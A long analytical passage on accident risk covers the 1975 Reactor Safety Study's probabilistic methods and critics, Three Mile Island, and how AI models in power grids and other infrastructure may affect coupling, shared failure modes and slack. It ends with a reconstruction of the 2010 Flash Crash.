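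Paul Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia tried to settle the dispute in *Normal Accident Theory versus High Reliability Theory* (2009). They argued that the two schools seem to disagree because they look at accidents at different points in time. But they thought that neither theory could be falsified as it stood, and that reconciling the two would not solve the problem.

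## The Reactor Safety Study's list of accidents

In 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its report number. It was the most ambitious attempt yet to list in advance the ways a reactor could fail, and it is the classic enumerated threat model with probabilities.

A 1957 government report had put an upper limit on the harm a large accident could do, but engineers did not think they could estimate how likely one was. According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed tools for estimating such probabilities by 1971. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a March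 1972 meeting between Stephen Hanauer, a commission adviser, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen proposed adding up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. Hanauer wondered whether they dared to try before they knew how. The work took three years and cost $3 million.

### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's method was probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list accident sequences, estimate the probability and consequence of each, and combine the results. His team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and runs forward in time. It splits at each safety system into a branch for success and a branch for failure, and every path ends in a damage state, such as "core intact" or "core melted". A fault tree runs backward from one failure to all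 the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it.

The table shows a small event tree, with invented numbers, for a reactor that loses its main feedwater once a year. The two backup feedwater pumps both fail once in a million demands, the relief valve sticks open once in 100, and the emergency cooling water fails once in 1,000.

| Backup feedwater | Relief valve | Emergency cooling water | Damage state | Times per year |
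|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Closes | Not needed | Core intact | About 0.99 |
| Works | Sticks open | Works | Leak, core intact | About 0.01 |
| Works | Sticks open | Fails | Core damaged | 0.00001 |
| Fails | – | – | Core damaged | 0.000001 |

Each frequency is the product of the probabilities along the path, so the third is 1 × 0.01 × 0.001. The frequencies of the two paths that damage the core add up to 0.000011, or one damaged core in about 90,000 years.

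Engineers calculate the figure for the backup pumps with a fault tree. If the water stops only when both pumps fail, the engineer connects the two failures with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. If a closed valve could also stop the water, the engineer connects it with an "or" gate and adds its probability. If somebody left the valve closed once in 10,000 times, it would be a hundred times more likely to stop the water than a failure of both pumps.

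Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought a real plant might have billions of paths, so analysts have to pick out the few that matter. Some events also fit badly into a diagram that allows only success or failure. A valve can leak, and a fire can vary in size and burn for minutes or hours.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. The NRC said in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

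### Two pumps with one weakness

Multiplying at an "and" gate ignores common-cause failures. The table's figure of one in a million is right for two backup pumps that each fail with probability 0.001, but only if they fail independently. Engineers often correct it with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from a cause that disables the other pump too. If *p* is the probability that one pump fails, the probability that both do is:

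β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With β at one tenth, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. The shared cause accounts for 99% of it. In the event tree, the last row rises to 0.0001 and the total for core damage rises tenfold. The path to core damage that had been the less likely of the two is now the more likely, so a regulator who trusted the first version would have spent money on the wrong one.

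Ignoring shared causes understates the probability of joint failure by a factor of roughly β/*p*, so the error grows as the parts become more reliable. For pumps that fail once in 10,000 uses, the true probability is about 1,000 times the naive estimate. Engineers can use the model without knowing what the shared cause is, provided they have records of pumps failing together. But the model applies only to similar parts doing the same job, and doesn't cover cases where a valve affects a gauge and the gauge misleads a person.

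Rasmussen's team used its own method for shared causes in the study's most notorious calculation. It estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail in a boiling water reactor. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times, which the team took as the lower bound. For the upper bound, it assumed that one failure in 100 would affect all three, which gives one in a million. Its final estimate was the geometric mean of the bounds, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the bounds would have been 500 times higher. Experience was also less reassuring than the estimate, because a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the entire shutdown system inoperable.

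### The Lewis review

The NRC appointed the review group in July 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired it, and its seven members included past critics and defenders. They reported in September 1978, six months before Three Mile Island. They thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty.

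The group accepted that nobody can list every accident sequence, so it looked for reasonable assurance that the missing ones added little to the total risk. It counted anything that doubled that risk as significant. The members disagreed about whether the study met this standard. Some were reassured that no new sequence of that size had appeared in several hundred reactor-years of operation, while others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, went further. He doubted that the method could ever show, for a system as complex as a nuclear plant, that the combined probability of known and unknown sequences was much lower than the limit already established by experience.

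The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, took the opposite view in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. It argued that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, the error was less than a factor of four.

The study did not list fire as an important cause of accidents, although a fire had already damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. On 22 March 1975, a worker there accidentally started a fire that burned through cables. Builders had run the cables closer together than the rules allowed, so the fire disabled systems that served as backups for one another. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team put the chance that this fire would melt the core at one in 300. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the team treated the time of failure as random, which gave the valves a 63% chance of failing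 sooner. They had actually failed because the tank of compressed air they shared ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

Lewis's group concluded that nobody could convincingly list every path that a common-cause failure might take. It recommended guarding against the initiating causes, most of which it believed were known and few enough to count. It named fire, earthquakes, violence, explosions, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and tsunamis, and storms. A sea wall, for example, can protect the pumps without anyone having to predict which ones the water would reach. But naming a cause does not ensure an adequate defence. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies and three cores melted. Human error is even harder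 to guard against, because it can enter at any point in an accident and not just at the beginning.

The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in response on 18 January 1979. The commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis had described as a public statement that reactors were safe rather than a summary of the report. They also stopped regarding the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. They supported wider use of the method, chiefly for comparing accident sequences, and told staff to send out the study only with a copy of the review. The staff had until 30 June to write detailed procedures, and the Three Mile Island accident happened before that deadline, on 28 March.

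### How much of Three Mile Island was on the list

The study covered the general type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came from small leaks of coolant, human error and transients, which are disturbances such as a loss of feedwater. Their event tree for transients in pressurized water reactors even included a path from lost feedwater to a relief valve that stuck open and leaked coolant. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not shifted its research or regulation to match the team's findings. The President's Commission later concluded from the study's own figures that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island in its first 400 or so reactor-years. That is compatible with the study's much lower estimate for core melt if nearly all such accidents end with the core intact, as Rasmussen's team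 assumed.

The study's model pressurized water reactor was a poor guide to Unit 2. Rasmussen's team analysed only two reactors in detail: Surry in Virginia, a pressurized water reactor made by Westinghouse, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling water reactor made by General Electric. The team then extended the results to 98 others. Surry's steam generators held enough water that a loss of feedwater seldom opened the relief valve. The steam generators at Unit 2, made by Babcock and Wilcox, could boil dry within minutes, and the valve opened routinely in that company's plants. A loss of feedwater was therefore much more likely to lead to a stuck valve at Unit 2 than at Surry. The NRC's 1989 draft of an updated study covered five plants, none of them made by Babcock and Wilcox.

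The study's main omission was the effect of a stuck valve on the operators' actions. It grouped small leaks by the size of the hole. But a leak from most pipes in the primary loop drains the pressurizer, so the gauge shows a low level and the operators keep the emergency water on. A leak from the top of the pressurizer can raise the level instead, which is why the operators of Unit 2 turned the water down. The event tree treats the stuck valve and the loss of cooling water as separate failures with separate probabilities, but at Unit 2 the first led to the second through a gauge that was working properly.

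The small event tree shows how much this could matter. Its third row assumes that the cooling water fails once in 1,000 times. If operators cut the water back in one stuck-valve accident out of ten, the row's value rises a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001, which is a thousand times the value for the other damaging path. One in ten is a guess, but crews did cut back the water at both Davis-Besse and Unit 2.

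Lewis's group had nearly described the problem. It wrote that an operator "attempting to follow normal procedures" could make an accident worse and that maintenance staff could leave safety equipment disabled, both of which happened at Unit 2. The group suspected that Rasmussen's team had overlooked sequences in which human error mattered, but it also thought the team had underrated operators' ability to save a plant, as operators had done at Browns Ferry. It saw no easy way to balance the two.

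The study therefore included the parts of this interaction but not the interaction itself. Event trees could have included it, since "operators keep the water on" is an easy branch to add. The memo by an engineer at another utility shows that someone could have thought of it.

### Everything nobody has thought of

The American risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick answered the objection about completeness in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined a risk assessment as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had said that the real table was infinite and that the dangerous scenarios were the ones nobody had written down. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a last row for all scenarios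 not yet thought of. This makes the table complete by definition, and the dispute is then about the probability of the last row. They suggested estimating it like that of any rare event, by applying Bayes' theorem to the available evidence.

The main evidence is the operating record, which was short in 1978. American utilities had run their largest reactors for about 300 reactor-years without melting a core. When *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the chance of a melt could have been as high as 1% per reactor-year, 200 times the study's figure. On this record alone, unlisted accidents could have been 200 times as likely as listed ones. Anyone who gave the last row a much smaller number was trusting the designers.

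Then a core melted. If the true rate had been one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years would have been about 2%. If EPRI was right that the estimate was at most four times too low, the chance would still have been below 8%. One accident cannot settle the rate, but it makes von Hippel's doubts look better founded than EPRI's confidence.

It is also unclear which row the accident belongs in. An analyst who describes it as "feedwater lost, valve sticks, cooling water fails" will put it under a listed scenario, leaving no accidents in the last row. An analyst who includes the misleading gauge will count it as unlisted and estimate the last row's frequency at about one in 400 reactor-years. The estimate depends on how much detail the analyst uses to describe the scenarios, and no fact about reactors determines the right amount.

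Engineers also fix faults once they discover them, so the past rate probably overestimates the future rate, by an amount that nobody can measure. The analyst can therefore honestly enter only an upper limit in the last row, with an explanation of how they arrived at it. The consequence column is harder still to fill in, because nobody can measure the harm from an accident that nobody has imagined.

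### Learning from partial accidents

Near-accidents provide more evidence than the few accidents that happened. Lewis's group recommended that the NRC analyse these precursors, and in 1979 the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100, a million trials will produce about one accident but about 100 cases in which the first two failures occur. The group gave a similar example but got the arithmetic wrong, writing that the first two failures would occur some 10,000 times before the accident had even a 1% chance of happening. On its own figures, the accident has a 1% chance of happening if the first two failures occur just once.

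Shared causes make double failures more likely and leave fewer single failures that could serve as warnings. If two independent pumps each fail once in 1,000 times, there are about 2,000 single failures for every double failure. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, there are only about 18.

To score a precursor, analysts take a plant's risk model, set whatever failed to "failed", leave everything else at its usual probability and calculate the chance of core damage. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, gives the example of an emergency pump that staff find has been broken for some time. In the small event tree, once a relief valve sticks, only the emergency cooling water can prevent core damage, so the event scores one in 1,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million,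 and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000.

In the programme's first report, Joseph Minarick and C. A. Kukielka (1982) found 169 precursors among about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. From these they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate for core melt. A few events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for most of this estimate.

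A score is only as accurate as the event tree used to calculate it. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues wrote that, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry, nobody had recognized a precursor of an accident missing from the study. Such a precursor had occurred at Davis-Besse a year earlier, when the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators found the open relief valve after about 20 minutes. The small event tree would score it at one in 1,000, because the tree has no branch for operators who turn the water off. Adding that branch with a probability of one in ten would raise the score to one in ten. The event was most valuable as evidence that the branch was missing, but someone had to read the report and ask why the operators had acted as they did to see that.

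### What American regulators do about the gap

The NRC's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855 (2017), distinguishes doubts about a risk model's completeness from doubts about its numbers or structure. For known omissions, such as earthquakes or accidents that start while the reactor is shut down, it directs analysts to extend the model or show that the omission cannot change the decision. For unknown omissions, it does not call for a probability. Regulators are instead to rely on several layers of protection, on safety margins and on monitoring the plant after a change.

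The NRC therefore assigns no number to Kaplan and Garrick's last row. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018) covers proposals to change a plant's licence, and a small calculated increase in risk is only one of the conditions they must meet. According to the guide, analysts have no method for calculating how an organization's performance affects the risk, the subject Perrow and the Berkeley researchers disagreed about.

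## How AI changes coupling and complexity in infrastructure

Perrow developed his theory for plants made up of pumps, valves, gauges and people. Companies that run power grids and transport and communications networks are now adding AI models to them. The models could make system accidents more likely if they make it harder to see how the parts affect one another, use up slack or give many operators the same weakness. They could also prevent accidents, because a model can monitor more instruments at once than a control-room crew.

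### Where AI is in use

The best evidence comes from electricity. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that American utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes work by the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections to the grid. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in their "growing dependency". OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists real-time load management among the uses, along with more recent decision-support tools made up of several AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions through software.

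Transport operators use AI to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American infrastructure published in December 2026, that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They add that it already improves the diagnosis of disease. A faulty model at a bank might send somebody an unneeded fraud alert, they write, but a faulty AI control system at a water or electricity utility might cut off the supply.

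Many of these systems only advise people, which leaves some slack. Staff may have weeks to notice a bad maintenance ranking, and engineers can review a connection plan before anyone builds it. People have much less time to catch errors in a system that balances load in real time, and trading programs, which played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, buy and sell without human approval.

AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run. Pendleton and colleagues point out that it needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a blackout shuts down the data centre that hosts the software grid staff use to plan the restoration of power. They lose the software when they most need it, so they restore power more slowly, including to the data centre. Backup generators would prevent this in a short blackout, but perhaps not in a long one. The cables at Browns Ferry created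 a similar shared weakness, but the distances are much greater in the blackout example, so the dependence is harder to see. Kolasky, one of the study's authors, wrote in *From Code to Concrete* that the possible consequences of failures in digital infrastructure were not well understood.

### Applying Perrow's theory to AI

Maas (2018), a legal scholar at Copenhagen University, argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many uses of AI may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because people cannot see how the models work, the models act too fast for anyone to stop them, and the organizations that run them have aims other than safety. He allowed for two kinds of exception. One is where people carry out a model's decisions slowly, as in criminal sentencing, and so have time to catch its mistakes. The other is healthcare, transport and infrastructure,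 where everyone involved wants safe operation and has a reason to share lessons. By this account, infrastructure is one of the better places to use AI, as long as people keep enough time to check it.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich started instead from the Berkeley researchers' work. His paper *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) proposed that people and AI should together form a high-reliability organization. The AI would look for anomalies in its own behaviour and the crew's, and could halt operations if it detected complacency or overconfidence. Dietterich also thought that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization could not be highly reliable. His example was face recognition by the South Wales Police, which caught 234 wanted people at 15 events and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff with time to spare could check every alarm, but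 an officer with a body camera facing an armed suspect could not. His idea of letting the AI halt operations is weaker. It suits a carrier deck, where stopping is nearly always safe, but not a power grid, where cutting off the supply is itself an accident.

Alan Chan's *Loss of Control* (2021), as summarized in Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, argued that designers choose which features a model considers and may discover only after an accident that they left out an important one. At Three Mile Island, for example, an AI model running Unit 2 in 1979 would have received the same misleading pressurizer reading as the operators, and no reading of the water level in the core.

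Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) tried in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* to combine Perrow's theory, high-reliability research and work on AI safety in one framework. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They classed current models as complex but loosely coupled, like universities, because "few systems pipe models together". They expected future models to be complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. They also added two properties to Perrow's: AI is easy to obtain, and it works only up to a certain level of accuracy.

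Their remark about coupling soon went out of date, because OpenAI began supporting plug-ins that connect its chatbot to other services. The newsletter *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* noted the change in its summary of their paper. By 2026 developers were building systems in which models vote on an answer, review one another's work or divide up a task. But connected models are not always tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, which depends on how much slack there is. A chain of ten models that produces a draft for an engineer to read next week is loosely coupled to the grid, while a single model that opens a circuit breaker is tightly coupled to it.

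This literature uses Perrow's terms more loosely than he did. Bianchi and colleagues cite the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 as evidence of complexity, but a model can be one part of a simple system. An operator can know what happens when a valve sticks without understanding the valve's metallurgy. They also write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow denied that it was a system accident. Most of their AI examples are component failures, such as a translation program turning "good morning" into "attack them". Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found malicious intent in eight, but they did not count how many involved interacting failures. The case that AI is prone to system accidents therefore rested on reasoning about its design, with little support from accident records.

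### Opacity and speed

Opacity matters most when it removes a point where someone could have caught an error. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which used to run in separate steps that engineers could check one at a time. A single neural network now does the whole job, so engineers have no separate steps to check. The newer system has fewer visible parts, but people understand less about how it turns input into output.

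Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older case that is closer to a system accident. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers introduced controllers that continually adjusted their own model of the plant. During long stable periods, the plant's signals contained too little information to keep the model accurate, so the controller's estimates drifted while everything appeared normal. The plant then suddenly began to oscillate, which gave the controller the information it needed to correct itself, and the plant settled down. Designers could not predict this "bursting" because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant. They have since found ways to reduce it, so it is now a listed hazard.

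Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses. Maas noted that nobody may know what a near-accident with an AI system looks like. American nuclear regulators can score a near-accident because they know which pump or valve failed. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A tool that explains the model's behaviour may help, but it can also mislead. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an explanation tool for a simulated household robot that was right about 90% of the time. They warn that misleading information can be worse than none, as with the conflicting pressure gauges at Three Mile Island.

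A system that acts quickly can make frequent errors even if its error rate is low. A person who makes 100 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake every ten days. A program with the same error rate that makes 100 decisions a second makes a mistake every ten seconds. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling by having the user confirm each action, which works only while the user is really checking. Maas cites the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft. The operators had nominal control but trusted the system, and he argues that people in that position approve even wrong requests out of habit.

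### Shared models as a common cause

If many operators use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each badly misjudge demand on one day in 100, independently. At least five of them would do so on the same day about once in 110,000 years. Then suppose they all adopt the same AI forecaster. It cuts each utility's bad days to one in 200, but one in ten of those comes from a flaw that affects every user. All ten would then misjudge demand together on one day in 2,000, or about once every five and a half years.

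Each utility's own record has improved, so none of them could see the new danger from that record alone. The numbers are invented, and real utilities already share causes of error such as the weather. The result depends mainly on the one-in-ten figure, which is β in the beta-factor model, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause.

Measurements suggest that using models from different suppliers provides less diversity than one might expect, though it is an obvious remedy and Maas and Dietterich both recommended diversity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and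 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

Errors matched more often when the models came from the same company, and also when both models were accurate, even if they had different makers and designs. This matters to an operator who runs two models and investigates whenever they disagree, because the check misses errors when both give the same wrong answer. On the four-option questions, it would miss 60% of joint errors, compared with 33% if the models picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may arise because people and models are both prone to certain wrong answers.

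Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Good employers would also reject some of the same weak applicants, so not all of the difference is a fault. But the simulation shows how correlated models can remove alternatives, which Perrow regarded as a source of slack.

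Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. If *n* forecasts have equally variable errors and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging them leaves this fraction of the variance:

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

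Averaging three forecasts with independent errors would leave 33% of a single forecast's error variance, but at a correlation of 0.77 it leaves 85%. Spiro called the models "a single oracle with noise" and noted that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

The 0.77 figure exaggerates what the models have in common, because Spiro measured every error against the same outcome. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. Spiro also found no sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, but his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

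Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks. After correction for tempting wrong answers, the pairs' agreement in error was still, on average, about 14% of the way from chance to complete agreement. Models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed more in text structure, measured by how well a compression program could shrink two answers together, tended to make more independent errors. On the same scale, agreement fell from about 17% among the most structurally similar pairs to 9% among the least similar. The relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.22) but had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no relationship to the independence of errors.

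A buyer could therefore test whether candidate models fail independently instead of assuming they do because they come from different suppliers. However, the correction attributes a wrong answer shared by every model to the question itself, and shared errors are the worst kind for infrastructure. None of the three studies tested models on grid forecasting or fault detection, so their results cannot be used to estimate β for a control room.

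### Lost skill and hidden workarounds

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. The operators who saved Browns Ferry needed to know their plant, as did the staff at Three Mile Island who improvised a way to keep coolant moving.

The staff who remain may pay less attention. *The Missing Variable* (2025) describes how complacency can develop unexpectedly when untrained, inattentive operators work with a highly reliable AI system. Reliability also makes this worse because a model that handles every routine problem leaves people with only the rare, difficult ones and no practice for them.

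Human-factors researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described a common pattern after an organization adopts powerful but opaque technology. Allspaw (2026) applied it to AI in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*. The technology raises expectations and brings new complexities, and staff invent workarounds to cope with both. Because the workarounds hide the complexities, the system appears from a distance to be running smoothly. Eventually something happens that the workarounds do not cover, and people reviewing it afterward blame human error.

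Allspaw describes a hypothetical company whose engineers use an AI agent to diagnose software failures. Experienced engineers learn to check its answers, but newer ones have had the agent since their first day and accept its answers as the diagnosis. When the agent leaves a critical signal out of a summary, an engineer applies the wrong fix. The company had rewarded speed and never set aside time for checking. The engineers rely on the agent to understand the state of the system, much as the operators relied on the pressurizer gauge to understand the state of the core.

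*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers a similar reading of Three Mile Island, in which informal workarounds had opened a wide gap between written procedures and actual practice. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that such a gap can go unnoticed for years because, in ordinary conditions, each group can work in its own way without interfering with the others. In an emergency, the groups suddenly have to work closely together, and they are no longer prepared to do so.

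### Competition for slack

According to HSToday, competitive pressure is helping to drive the adoption of AI in infrastructure. Maas thought that rivalry would also discourage developers from sharing incident reports, because the reports might reveal how their models work. Many utilities have no competitor selling power over the same wires, but they have to meet rising demand, partly from AI data centres, and one way to do that is to run equipment closer to its limits.

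Reason's article describes how an AI model could use up slack while doing what its owner asked. A model that allocates a company's supplies to maximize output would keep no reserve stock, because reserves add nothing to output on a normal day. The company would then be helpless when deliveries stopped. Managers cut stocks this way before they had AI, and an owner could tell the model to account for the cost of a shortage. But someone has to think of that cost beforehand, which is the missing-feature problem Chan describes.

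### Warning and spare capacity

AI can also help people notice problems earlier. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed better detection of and response to cyber threats among the benefits for infrastructure operators. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that support grid operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

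Such tools address weaknesses that contributed to Three Mile Island, where the computer printout lagged far behind events and the NRC could not keep up with utilities' reports. A language model could read a year of those reports in an afternoon. It might have connected the Davis-Besse accident with other reports of stuck relief valves, although someone would still have needed to ask why the operators cut back the emergency cooling water.

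A monitor is most useful if it fails independently of the system it monitors. If both use the same model, data centre or sensors, one fault can disable the system and prevent the warning. Maas wrote that monitors and automatic shutdowns are also extra parts that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly.

AI may also be better at preventing ordinary failures than at preventing system accidents. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI copes with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with cascading failures that its training didn't cover. They recommend limiting what AI can do alone and having people oversee it more closely where the consequences of failure are worse.

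Whether AI adds slack often depends on how people use the improvements it brings. A utility with a better demand forecast can keep its old reserve and be safer, or cut the reserve and save money. Faster planning of grid connections adds slack if it brings new power stations online sooner, but reduces slack if it brings new data centres online sooner.

### Measuring the effect in a particular system

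An operator could test for tight coupling by planting errors in the model's output during unannounced drills and timing how long staff take to notice and stop them. If that takes longer than the errors would take to do irreversible damage, the system is tightly coupled, even if a person officially approves every action. To test for lost skill, the operator could switch the AI off for one shift each year and record how much slower or less capable the staff become.

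Neighbouring operators could estimate β by giving all their models the same difficult past cases, such as an ice storm or a failed sensor, and counting the errors the models share. Regulators could compare reserves of power, equipment and staff before and after operators adopted AI to see whether they had kept the slack it created.

AI makes accident records harder to interpret, because it will probably prevent the small, frequent failures first. Researchers could compare utilities that adopt AI at different times, counting near misses with a single cause separately from those in which several failures interacted. If only the single-cause near misses declined, AI would have made the parts more reliable without reducing the risk of the accidents Perrow described.

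## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% or more in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, without any news that could explain either movement. Automated programs did much of the trading, and investigators did not trace the crash to a malfunction in any of them. Staff at two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited version of the report's summary, which times the events almost to the second.

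### From 2:32 to 3:00

Markets had begun the day badly amid fears about European debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buyers were becoming scarce in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Standing orders to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had traded partly by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

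High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and hold few positions for long, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, when they accounted for a third of all trading. The rise in volume made the fund company's program sell faster. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between linked products, spread the fall to the share market. They bought the E-mini after its price dropped and sold either the equivalent shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY also fell about 3%.

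Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth and ended up with only about 200 more. Standing buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%. Duffy (2010), the head of CME's parent company, told a Senate committee that sales of just 1,100 contracts had moved the price 12.75 points in the last half-second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

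Individual shares were still falling. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew. Some orders to sell "at the market" could then be matched only with stub quotes, token offers to buy for as little as a penny that market makers posted because they always had to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

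By 3:00 most prices were normal again. Over 98% of the shares traded since 2:40 had sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from it. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled all of those trades.

### Rules that removed the buyers

Each of the programs and firms followed a rule that made sense by itself.

| Rule | Purpose | Effect on 6 May |
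|---|---|---|
| Sell 9% of the last minute's volume | Avoid swamping the market | Selling sped up as traders resold to one another |
| Keep holdings small | Limit losses | High-frequency traders soon became sellers |
| Buy the cheaper of two linked products and sell the dearer | Profit from price differences | The fall spread to shares |
| Pause when prices move too far | Let people check the data | Buyers vanished from many shares at once |
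| Always quote a price | Let others trade at any time | Shares sold for a penny |

The volume target created a feedback loop. Suppose other traders resell each contract among themselves *k* times after the program sells it. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + *k* contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09 × (1 + *k*) more in the next minute. If *k* is 5, the program ends up selling about twice as fast as it would with no reselling. If *k* is above about 10, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract, and the rate keeps growing until something interrupts it. Nobody has established *k* for that afternoon, but in the seconds before the pause high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they kept.

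The program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. It usually is, but the reselling made volume as misleading as the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island.

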